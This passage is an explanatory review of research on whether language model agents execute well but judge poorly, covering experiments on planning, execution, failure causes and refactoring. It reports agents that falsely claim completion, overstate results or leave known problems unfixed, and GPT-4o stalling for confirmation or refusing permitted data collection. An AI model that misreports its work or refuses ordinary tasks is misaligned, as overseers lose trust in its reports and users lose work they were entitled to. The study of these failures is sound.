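# Do language model agents really pair strong execution with weak judgment?

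## What the claim says and what would test it

A language model agent is a system in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a code editor. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says more briefly that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Companies now use agents to fix bugs, rewrite old programs in new languages, run machine-learning experiments and draft research papers.

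Many people who work with agents report that an agent follows instructions quickly and competently, but when it has to decide something for itself, it plans poorly, picks an awkward design, spends effort on the wrong thing or stops too early. The split claim, which comes from these reports, is that agents are strong at execution (carrying out steps that someone has already decided) and weak at judgment (deciding what to do when several options are open), and that the two are separate abilities. If the claim is right, a person who supervises an agent should make the decisions and leave the steps to the agent. Otherwise, that person may be watching the wrong part of the work.

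A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into action. For example, if the model writes a command to run a program's tests, the scaffold runs it, adds any resulting error message to the model's input and asks for the next command. The scaffold also determines which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work stays in view. "Agent" usually means the model and scaffold together, and the claim that agents pair strong execution with weak judgment is about that combination. A poor decision by an agent may therefore come from the scaffold rather than the model. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the programmer Michael Lynch (2026) uses "agent" for the scaffold alone and blames it, not the model, for bad task management. Lynch's example is OpenCode, a scaffold that split a new feature into ten subtasks and worked through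 them one at a time, though they could have run in parallel.

### Who makes the claim, and where they draw the line

In software, the claim usually compares agents to a junior employee who never tires. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and coined the phrase "vibe coding", likens agents to interns in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), the edited record of a talk to start-up founders. He leaves people in charge of "aesthetics, judgment, taste, and oversight". In *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, written in November 2025, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, lists "junior execution at infinite scale" as a strength and concedes that Devin cannot take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgment. But the review also rates Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution", which is nearly the reverse of the claim.

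In AI research the corresponding words are "engineering" and "research taste". David Owen of Epoch AI made a similar distinction after interviewing eight AI researchers. His *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) reports that they described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Forming hypotheses and planning seemed to take them relatively little time. Engineering, mostly coding and debugging, took far more, even for senior people, and the project needed both. Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), adds that participants thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. These were the expectations of eight people, not measurements. Two years later, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divided the same work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each task. Abilities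 could therefore divide along many lines other than the one between engineering and research taste.

Research taste is the non-engineering skill people mention most. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes it as the judgment of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their outcomes. The paper also cites a risk assessment by the independent evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four frontier AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. But companies may leave such decisions to people for accountability, so this finding alone does not prove that agents have weak judgment.

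The clearest statement of the claim from a developer is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic says that in engineering, "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method", and that in research its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. It says the large gap that remains is in choosing goals. Two months later, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) concluded from two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents "can do the engineering of AI research" but struggle with other critical parts of it, including knowing when a problem has an adequate answer.

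These sources divide execution from judgment in different places. Anthropic gives the agent the choice of method and leaves only the choice of goals to people. Karpathy wants people to keep the specification, the plan and the main design decisions. Kirgis and colleagues place much of the trouble late in the work, when an agent should notice that its approach has failed or that its evidence is too thin. A finding that agents design software well would count against Karpathy's version of the claim but not Anthropic's.

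The claim can also be disputed in two different ways. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that people who see a model fail at a long task are often wrong to conclude that it cannot reason. The model may know the right plan and follow it for a while before making a mistake in carrying it out, in which case execution is the weak part. Anthropic accepts that models' judgment lags behind their execution but doubts that the gap will last. It suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability", which models lack at first and then acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

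### One small job, four decisions

Sinha and colleagues define three terms that make the dispute testable. *Planning* is deciding what steps to take and in what order. *Execution* is carrying out those steps. *Knowledge* is information about the different types of step and how to combine them. Their example is an agent that books a flight. One plan would be to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for each flight, then apply any discounts, then choose by cost and travel time. Writing that list is planning, and following it is execution. Knowing how a reward programme changes the price is knowledge, which is a separate category because misreading the programme's rules is neither a planning error nor an execution error. To study execution alone, the experimenter therefore has to provide both the knowledge and a correct plan, as Sinha and colleagues do in an experiment built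 from dictionary look-ups and running sums.

Planning in this sense is narrower than what people mean when they complain about an agent's judgment. They complain about at least four kinds of decisions: the plan (which steps to take, and in which order), the design (what form the solution takes), the priorities (what matters most and what can wait), and stopping (when the work is good enough, or hopeless).

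Anthropic's example of the simplest kind of assignment, the kind a newcomer gets from someone else, is "The export button isn't working, please fix it." Suppose the button should download a customer's invoices from an invoicing website as a spreadsheet. An agent must first choose a plan. It can try to reproduce the fault, read the server's error log or look through recent code changes. Say it reads the log and learns that the server stops the export after thirty seconds, which affects only customers with thousands of invoices.

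Next, the agent has to choose a design. Raising the limit to two minutes takes one line of code and will work until the customers grow. Building the spreadsheet in the background and emailing a link will keep working for longer, but it takes a day and changes what the customer sees. While reading the code, the agent also notices that exports include invoices from deleted accounts and that an unrelated test fails. It now has to set priorities, because including the deleted accounts may breach privacy and matter more than the button, but nobody asked about it. Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop. If it tries the button on a test account with three invoices, sees a spreadsheet and reports success, the large customers still have no export. This is a false completion, a report that a task is done when it is not. An agent with the opposite fault keeps working after the task is done and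 rewrites a module that already worked.

Suppose instead that a senior developer makes all four decisions in advance. The agent must build the file in the background, email a link, leave everything else alone and stop once the largest customer's export arrives. Someone still has to choose how long the link works, who can open it, what happens if the background job fails halfway and whether the spreadsheet includes cancelled invoices. The senior developer did not think of these questions, so the agent will settle them, perhaps without any sign that it has done so. If it makes a link that opens for anyone who has the address, it creates a security hole while doing what looked like pure execution.

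Karpathy describes a real case of this kind. Users of a small app called MenuGen sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. Karpathy's agent matched purchases to users by comparing their Stripe and Google email addresses. The code was plausible, but many people use different addresses for the two, so a customer could pay and receive nothing. Crediting a purchase to the user who made it requires a design decision about how to identify that user, even though it sounds like a step to carry out. Karpathy's answer was a permanent user ID.

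Whether a step counts as execution or judgment therefore depends on how much the instructions leave open. Almost any instruction about software leaves the agent some choices, whereas an instruction to sum dictionary entries leaves none. When an experiment supplies a plan, a more detailed plan moves choices from the agent to the plan's writer, so an agent can look better at "execution" simply because its instructions were longer.

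### Three conditions and four rival explanations

The claim that agents execute well but judge poorly first requires that they succeed when given a plan. If they fail even with a plan, poor judgment cannot be their main problem.

For the claim to hold, agents must also do much worse when they have to choose what to do than when they follow instructions, and their drop must be larger than that of competent people facing the same choices. The comparison with people is needed because choosing is harder than following instructions for everyone. Suppose agents finish 90% of a set of jobs with a supplied plan and 60% without one, while experienced developers drop from 95% to 65%. Both groups lose thirty points, so this result would not show that agents are especially weak in judgment.

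The third condition is that the gap remains when task length, clarity of instructions and ease of checking are equal. The important distinction here is between verifiable tasks, which a program can score, for example by running tests, and open-ended tasks, which an expert must judge. Kirgis and colleagues point out that automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap, but limits an evaluation to success that fits a metric chosen in advance.

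The distinction between verifiable and open-ended work differs from the one between execution and judgment, so a task with a verifiable result can still require judgment. One of Owen's interviewees gave the example of an agent that has to raise a model's score on some measure from 75% to 80%. A program can check the score, but the agent has to work out for itself how to improve it.

| | A program can score the result | An expert must judge the result |
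|---|---|---|
| **Supplied plan** | Convert 500 files by a written recipe, with tests for each | Write up finished results under headings that a researcher has fixed |
| **The agent chooses** | Raise a model's score from 75% to 80% by any method | Answer a research question and write a paper about it |

Everyday impressions of the split mostly come from comparing the top left corner with the bottom right. Those corners differ in two ways, and usually in a third, because the research paper also takes far longer.

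Length is the first rival explanation: small errors accumulate over many steps, whatever kind of steps they are. Sinha and colleagues give the arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and cannot repair a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. The horizon length *H*, the number of steps at which its chance of a faultless run falls to a set level *s*, is then approximately

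*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

With *s* at one half, an agent that is right 99% of the time has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a horizon of about 693. If the 99% agent is equally reliable at choosing what to do and at carrying it out, it will finish a 20-step job with a supplied plan 82% of the time. It will finish a 200-step project, with its choices counted among the steps, 13% of the time. An observer would report strong execution and weak judgment, even though the agent is assumed to be equally good at both. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are crude, because real models sometimes correct themselves and their accuracy may not stay constant. A wrong plan at step one can also waste all the steps after it, so errors of judgment may do more damage than slips in execution even when they are no more frequent.

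The second rival explanation is vague instructions. An agent may choose badly because it lacks information that an employee would have picked up at work. Cognition's appraisal fits this explanation, since the company writes that Devin needs the component structure, colour codes and spacing values in advance for visual design.

The third is missing feedback. An agent that can run tests learns of its mistakes in time to fix them, but it gets no such feedback when it has to choose a research question. Karpathy suggests a deeper cause in how models are trained. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on work that a program can check, so code improves and taste lags. If he is right, the split in current models is real, but it should shrink wherever somebody finds a way to reward good choices.

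Last, the human standard may be noisy. Where experts disagree, even an excellent judge will seem to make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. An agent exactly as good as the second committee would therefore seem wrong about a quarter of the time if it were graded against the first committee's decisions.

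### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments that give the model a plan address the first condition. They let the experimenter set the length of a task, though the tasks are usually much simpler than real jobs. Choice tests give a model a decision, such as which of two proposals to pursue, and compare its answer with the later outcome or with experts' answers. These tests almost eliminate task length as a factor, and they can meet the second condition if people answer the same questions. But the model does not have to notice that there is a decision to make, which was half the difficulty with the export button.

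Projects judged by experts again require the agent to make all four decisions. They are the closest tests to real work, but they are expensive, so there are few of them. Their results also seldom show which decision made a project fail. Logs can show this because they record what the agent did at each step. Incident reports can do the same for spectacular failures, but they don't cover sensible decisions, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents choose badly.

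Field data from repositories and companies provide the large samples that case studies lack. A typical measure is the share of an agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that maintainers accept. These data are subject to selection bias. People who believe that agents execute well but judge poorly give them well-specified jobs, so a high acceptance rate may reflect the good judgment of whoever assigned the work.

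Only comparisons across models and over time can directly test the last part of the claim, that execution and judgment are separate abilities. If they are separate, some models should be good at one and poor at the other, and improvements in execution should not reliably bring improvements in judgment. If the two improve together from model to model, a single underlying ability is the simpler explanation, even if agents still choose less well than they execute.

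## Experiments that separate planning from execution

If agents execute well and judge poorly, they should do well when given a correct plan. Some researchers have tested this by supplying the plan and measuring only how the agent carries it out. Others have graded plans without running them, or sorted failed runs by cause. The controlled experiments mostly find weaker execution than the claim implies, while several of the studies that sorted failures attribute most of them to problems with understanding and strategy. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in task length, model strength and what each study counts as execution.

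### A task with nothing left to decide

The dictionary task that Sinha and colleagues built comes closest to pure execution. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a random whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the experimenter names one or more of the words, and the model looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after those two words is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, it falls to −39. The experimenter supplies both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to work out the sums.

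In the main experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3, all open models. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest of each family got the first answer right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge and most of the smaller ones could already do a single step.

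Models did the look-up alone, or the addition alone, almost perfectly over long runs. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The hard part is keeping track of a changing state while doing something else. Agents have to do this too, for instance when they keep track of which files they have already changed.

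### Errors that breed errors

The share of faultless runs shrank as runs got longer, and accuracy on single turns fell too. If a model had the same small chance of a slip at every turn, only the share of faultless runs would shrink. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to whatever total it had last reported, so carrying forward one early mistake would not have lowered accuracy on later turns.

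Models might get worse simply because the text in front of them grows, or because that text contains their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a version in which a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm, although this effect nearly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models, including the largest, did worse as the share of planted errors rose. They call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training, because a language model learns to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong totals probably continues with another one.

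Reasoning before answering fixed this fault in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Other remedies were less dependable. Telling models to recheck their totals helped Gemma for a while, until the rechecking filled its context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the last few turns helped, but only because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, which is true of few real projects.

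Sinha and colleagues also examined failed agent runs on less artificial tasks, which another group had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world). One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are one team's readings, and the team warns that judging whether a step is correct on such tasks is subjective.

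Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley found a similar pattern when they annotated 310 runs by agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Runs by the open model GPT-OSS-120B showed an average of 5.3 kinds of failure each, compared with 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. One early mismatch in reasoning could lead to a series of invented facts. If the first error was in reasoning, counting the later ones would wrongly suggest that execution was the problem.

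Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. In another version of the dictionary task, the experimenters gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All four models date from 2025 and have successors, so the scores are out of date, but they show how widely execution can vary between models given the same plan.

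An agent with a terminal wouldn't need to do these sums itself, since it could write a short script and be right every time. Sinha and colleagues reply that many steps in real reasoning are too fuzzy to hand to a program, and that calling the right tool also takes reliable execution. They describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The experiment therefore supports their narrower argument that failure at a long job is not in itself evidence of poor planning.

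### How length decides which part looks weak

The formula for horizon length given earlier, *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), comes from setting *p*<sup>*H*</sup>, the chance of *H* correct steps in a row, equal to the chosen level *s* and taking logarithms of both sides. When errors are rare, ln(*p*) is close to −(1 − *p*), so the horizon at *s* = 0.5 is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon about ten times as long, from 69 steps at 99% reliability to 693 at 99.9%.

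Short tests can hide large differences in how many steps a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% adds about a fifth of a step to the horizon, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35 steps. By the same formula, with *s* at 0.8, GPT-5's list of 2,176 words corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's 432 to about one in 1,900, so a test of single look-ups would hardly distinguish the two models.

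Suppose an agent picks the right plan 90% of the time, a wrong plan always fails, and the job takes 50 steps that are each 99% reliable. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.99<sup>50</sup>, which is 0.9 × 0.605, or about 54%. Out of 100 attempts, 10 fail because the plan was wrong and about 36 because of a slip in carrying out a good plan. Execution causes more than three times as many failures as planning, even though the agent is ten times as likely to get the plan wrong as any one step. Perfect planning would raise the success rate only to just over 60%, while perfect execution would raise it to 90%.

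The balance shifts with the number of steps and their reliability, even if planning stays exactly as good:

| Steps in the job | Reliability of each step | Successes per 100 attempts | Failures from a wrong plan | Failures from a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 99% | 54 | 10 | 36 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 55 | 10 | 35 |

An observer would blame the failures of the agent in the second row on execution. If its developer then cut its slips to a tenth, as in the third row, the observer would blame planning, even though the planning had not changed. If the agent then took on jobs ten times as long, execution would look like the problem again. Self-conditioning makes long jobs harder than the table suggests, while an agent's ability to notice and fix its slips makes them easier.

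### Web tasks with the plan supplied

Web browsing is a more realistic test, because an agent has to find its way around pages that nobody designed for it. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the GameStop shop nearest to a given postcode and setting it as the home store. Experts had already marked the intermediate points that each task has to pass through. GPT-5 nano, a small model, turned these points into written plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. The plans averaged three steps. For example, the plan for finding deals at the Great Escape, an amusement park, was to open the park's page and then go to its ticket store.

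With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it jumped to directly did not exist. In one run it tried and failed three times to pick the Great Escape from a menu.

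Task length cannot explain these results. With the supplied plans, GPT-5 nano took about seven actions per task. By the formula, a 36% success rate over seven actions means that each action was about 87% reliable. This estimate is rough because the agent could retry, but it is far below the 99% in the examples above.

Planning seems to have hurt GPT-5 nano's performance less. When it wrote its own plans in ordinary language, it left out only 4% of the steps in the expert plans. Its usual fault was too much detail, such as splitting one step into several or assuming a button that might not exist. When it wrote plans in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, it did almost as well as with the expert plans.

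All three models are small and cheap, which limits what can be concluded from this result. A frontier model might handle the menus far better, and planning could then become the larger problem, as in the third row of the table. The agents also worked from a text version of each page, not an image. GPT-5 nano itself judged which runs had succeeded, and the researchers agreed with it in 43 of the 50 cases they checked.

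The study also shows that a supplied plan can leave small decisions to the agent. One agent that had to filter for the "Safety department" pressed a button labelled "Safety" and landed on a page about the company's safety practices. Aghzal and colleagues count this as poor execution. But the plan did not specify which button to press or how to tell whether it was the right one, so the error was also a small misjudgment.

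Agents succeeded substantially more often when they could revise their own plans once after a failed attempt. The revised plans resembled the expert plans less than the originals did, but the agents carried out more of their steps. A good plan has to suit the agent that will follow it, and a failed attempt to use a menu, for example, gives the agent information that the expert didn't have.

### Better plans, slightly better results

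Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, measured planning without execution. They gave 12 models a total of 4,209 cases and graded the plans without running them. In some cases a model had to write the whole plan in advance, including every use of a tool. In others it saw part of a run, with the results so far, and chose the next one to three actions. A language model did the grading and accepted a plan only if it was logical, executable and met every requirement. The percentages of correct plans for five of the models were as follows:

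| Model | Whole plan in advance | Next steps, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 |

GPT-4o could often pick a sensible next step but could rarely plan a whole task, whereas GPT-5 was almost equally good at both, so planning involves more than one skill. Even strong planners were easy to distract. When Sun, Wang and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell from 77% to 55%. Models also often failed to decline impossible tasks. When a task lacked essential information, GPT-5 refused 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 19%. Deciding that a task cannot be done requires judgment about when to stop, so these results give some support to the claim that agents execute well but judge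 poorly, at least for models of 2025.

The benchmark also tests whether better plans lead to better work. In one part, three models wrote and carried out a plan for each of 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents. Gemini 3 Pro then criticised the plans, and the models revised them and tried the tasks again. The share of GPT-4o's plans that the grader accepted rose from 35% to 65.5%, but its average task score rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of accepted plans rose from 43% to 83.5% and the task score from 0.62 to 0.69. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the share rose from 32.5% to 62.5% and the score from 0.58 to 0.61.

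The gains are consistent, as Sun, Wang and colleagues stress, but small. If the trend continued linearly until every plan was correct, the three models would still average only between 0.65 and 0.72. They may lose the rest in execution, or the grading may be a poor guide to which plans work. GPT-4o scored 0.56 when the grader accepted barely a third of its plans, so it must often have succeeded with plans that the grader rejected. The critic also used the same error categories as the grader, so a revised plan could get a better grade without becoming much more useful.

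### Plans that agents declare and do not keep

A better plan can help only if the agent follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on household chores, web browsing and software repair. The model first wrote a plan, which then became part of the input to an ordinary agent loop. The loop picked one action at a time after seeing the result of the last, and it did not have to follow the plan. A rule-based program then checked whether the agent had carried out every declared step in order, ignoring any extra actions in between.

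Agents mostly did not keep to their plans. On three of the four benchmarks, they kept to them in 22% to 45% of runs, except for one model, Gemma 4, which did so in only 12% of runs on software repair. On the fourth, the web-browsing test WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household chores, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

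These percentages are less reliable than they look. Two people who checked 100 of the runs agreed only moderately about which agents had kept to their plans (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Leaving a plan can also be good judgment if the plan was bad or the situation changed.

Oota and colleagues therefore built four executors that each enforce a particular way of working. One follows a fixed plan to the end, one revises the plan after each step, one gives subgoals to separate workers, and one tries several plans and keeps the best result. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ordinary loop with a plan completed 48% of the household chores. The executor with separate workers completed 84% without repeating whole tasks, and it raised the success rate on software repair from 36% to 44%.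 The executor that tries several plans completed 92% of the chores, but comparing it with the ordinary loop is unfair because this executor gets several attempts at each task.

The executor that simply follows a fixed plan helped much less. It completed 56% of the chores with DeepSeek and 55% with Qwen3.6, which had already reached 54% in the ordinary loop. So most of the gain came from software that divides up the work, revises the plan or tries again. The model's own ability was the same throughout, so an agent's poor execution may be due to its scaffold.

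The models were also poor at choosing between the four ways of working. DeepSeek would have completed 92% of the chores by always trying several plans, but it completed 72% when it chose a method for each task. None of the three models matched methods to tasks reliably better than a random shuffle of its own choices would have. This is limited evidence of weak judgment, because on three of the benchmarks there was almost nothing to gain from varying the method by task once Oota and colleagues allowed for repeated attempts. DeepSeek's clearer mistake was choosing the most effective method too rarely overall.

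### Counting failures by cause

Failed runs on ordinary tasks can also show where agents go wrong, if someone can tell why each run failed. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, ran three agent frameworks on 34 programming tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. The researchers read the logs, identified 19 causes of failure, and grouped them under planning, execution and the final response.

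One case from Lu and colleagues shows why such sorting is difficult. An agent requested a column by name, but the real name contained an extra space, so the request failed. The agent then tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty result and kept trying until it reached its turn limit. Lu and colleagues use this run to illustrate failures in the final phase. But the first fault was a coding error, and an agent with better judgment would have printed the column names after the request failed. Correcting either fault might have saved the run, so neither is the only cause.

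GPT-4o also completed fewer tasks than its smaller version in all three frameworks. In the logs, it sometimes wrote a valid plan and then stopped to ask for confirmation, or refused to collect data from a website. These failures don't clearly count as either planning or execution errors.

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) blame execution much less. Their benchmark consists of projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks, in fields from finance to manufacturing. Programs score most of the results. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, passed 13% of the public tasks. Roughly three quarters of its failures were in understanding or approach, and Sun, Han and colleagues conclude that agents are limited mainly by their knowledge of the field. For example, agents tended to write improvised scripts where a professional would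 have used specialised software.

This result supports the split claim less strongly than it first appears, because the failures may come from missing knowledge rather than poor judgment. An agent that has never learned how engineers use a design program may reason well from what it does know and still choose the wrong approach. A run that starts from a misunderstanding also doesn't show whether the agent could have carried out the right approach. Although a program can score the result, the agent cannot see the reference answers, so it may not discover its mistake in time to fix it. The three-quarters figure also describes only one older model in one scaffold. Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists pass rates of up to 45.9%, though on a revised set of tasks that does not allow a direct comparison.

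The answer can depend on the strength of the model, even on the same tasks. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) covers 100 failed runs, by twelve models, in which the instructions did not fully match the project's requirements. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled evidence about the true requirements. In 21 of those 72, the agent never fixed a violation that its own check had printed. Another 24 runs collapsed, for instance into a loop of identical calls. Collapse accounted for 14 of the 18 failures by small open models but only 12% of those by frontier models. Execution would therefore look like the main weakness in a study of only the small models, and judgment in a study of only the frontier models. The table of slips and wrong plans predicts this shift as steps become more reliable.

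Different tasks also produce different failures. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tool use, 49% of failures over 54,000 runs came from not gathering all the information the task needed. In another 32% the agent never reached a necessary tool, and in 18% it made up a tool's inputs. Under 2% came from confusing similar tools on different servers. However, the automatic classifier that sorted the failures had no working category for taking a wrong branch, so that kind of planning error could not appear in the totals.

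According to *FrontierPhysics* (2026), agents that attempt physics research fail more often because they don't think rigorously than because they make mistakes in physics. For example, they check a result with a method that rests on the same wrong assumption. They also miss key papers.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records every failure pattern found in 800 research runs by eight models. Many other studies assign one main cause to each failure, which hides how often causes occur together. In 83% of runs, agents knew about a problem but did not correct it, and in 78% they claimed more than they had shown. Conclusions did not fit the method in 78% of runs, the implementation differed from what it should have been in 72%, and the validation was circular in 69%. The average run therefore had almost four of these five faults. If each run had been assigned only one cause, the share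 attributed to each cause would have depended largely on the rule for choosing it.

One possible rule is to count only the first error in each failed run. *DataClawBench* (2026), which tests financial data analysis, records the first milestone that each failed run missed. Most agents often missed the first milestone, before they had gathered basic evidence, while stronger agents tended to get further. This count helps identify where to intervene, but it ignores later decisions to continue with a doubtful number or give up, which also contributed to failures according to the benchmark's analysis.

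Some failures are caused by the task, not the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* studies defective software tasks, on which a good agent could receive a failing grade. Human labellers agreed closely about what was to blame, with a kappa of 0.929, and a model that could run the code and tests came close to their level. It is evidently easier to decide between a broken task and a faulty agent than between two faults of the same agent.

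*Who&When Pro* avoids the problem of labelling the causes of failures by planting them. It replays a successful run up to a chosen step, inserts an error there and lets the run fail, a process repeated 12,326 times. Because the origin of each failure is known, the paper can test whether a language model finds it. But each planted failure starts from a single error in an otherwise successful run, and the research runs with almost four faults each suggest that natural failures are seldom so simple.

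## Experiments on design choices in code

A program can pass every test and still be badly designed, so we learn little about whether agents choose good designs by counting failed runs. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, define a system's architecture, or overall design, as how the system divides into parts and which parts may depend on which. In the invoicing website described earlier, one part might calculate tax and another might draw the pages. A new tax rate takes one edit if the tax rule is in one place, but three if programmers have copied it into the export button, the invoice page and the monthly report, and somebody will eventually forget one of them.

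Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for instance by merging those three copies of the tax rule. Tests can check whether a refactoring broke anything, but not whether it was worth doing. Choosing what to refactor takes judgment, and making the change consistently across many files takes careful execution, so researchers can use refactoring to compare the two directly.

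### The same change with and without instructions

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 large refactorings that human developers made in 87 open-source projects. The average refactoring changed about 2,600 lines in 92 files. The agent receives the project as it stood before the change, without the later history. In the instructed track, it also gets a description of the developer's change, about 1,900 characters long. In the open track, it instead gets a focus area of about 38 characters, such as "Improve internal organization and naming".

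Thillen and colleagues score both tracks in the same way. They first run the project's own tests, about 1,600 per task, to see whether the software still works. Then they apply about 81 rules per task that search the code for patterns. Some rules require a pattern that the developer introduced, and others require that a pattern the developer removed is gone. The rules mostly leave the agent free to choose its own names and layout. The alignment score for a task is

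alignment = *P* × (rules satisfied ÷ all rules),

where *P* is 1 if the tests show no major new failures and 0 otherwise. The developer's own change scores 100%, and untouched code scores 0%.

The table below gives the average scores in percent. For the third column, the agent wrote a plan from the focus area and then started fresh to carry it out. For the last column, it wrote five plans, and a language model that had read the full description picked the one closest to the developer's change.

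| Agent | Detailed instructions | Focus area only | Focus area, plan first | Focus area, closest of five plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Thillen and colleagues conclude that agents implement well-specified refactorings well, and that judgment about what to refactor is a key bottleneck. The first part of that conclusion fits only GPT-5.2. With detailed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini satisfied about two thirds of the rules, but their code passed the tests in fewer than half of the tasks. Sonnet 4.5 tended to run search-and-replace commands across the whole project, which in the case studies sometimes left code that would not build. GPT-5.2 made many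 small, targeted edits and passed the tests in 76% of tasks, but it cost more, at $5.17 per task compared with $3.46.

The agents differed greatly in how well they carried out the same instructions. But when given only a focus area, they matched the developer's choice at very similar rates, and the only statistically reliable difference was between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3. This might mean that being better at execution doesn't make an agent better at judgment. It might also mean that a focus area contains too little information for any agent or person to do well.

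### What a second developer would score

The open track measures agreement with one developer's choice, and a large project usually offers many reasonable refactorings. Thillen and colleagues did not test people on the task, and they write that they cannot predict a realistic upper bound for human alignment. Without a human baseline, we can't tell from the result whether agents lose more than competent people do when they have to choose for themselves. The agents' scores would be strong evidence of poor judgment if a second developer scored 60% from the same 38 characters, but almost no evidence if that developer scored 10%.

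Four tasks that Thillen and colleagues examined closely suggest that the wording of the focus area matters a lot. In one, the agents had to "Modernize type declarations across the codebase" of a project written in Go. A recent version of Go had introduced a shorter name for a common type, so the request nearly named the change. GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule and Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 93%.

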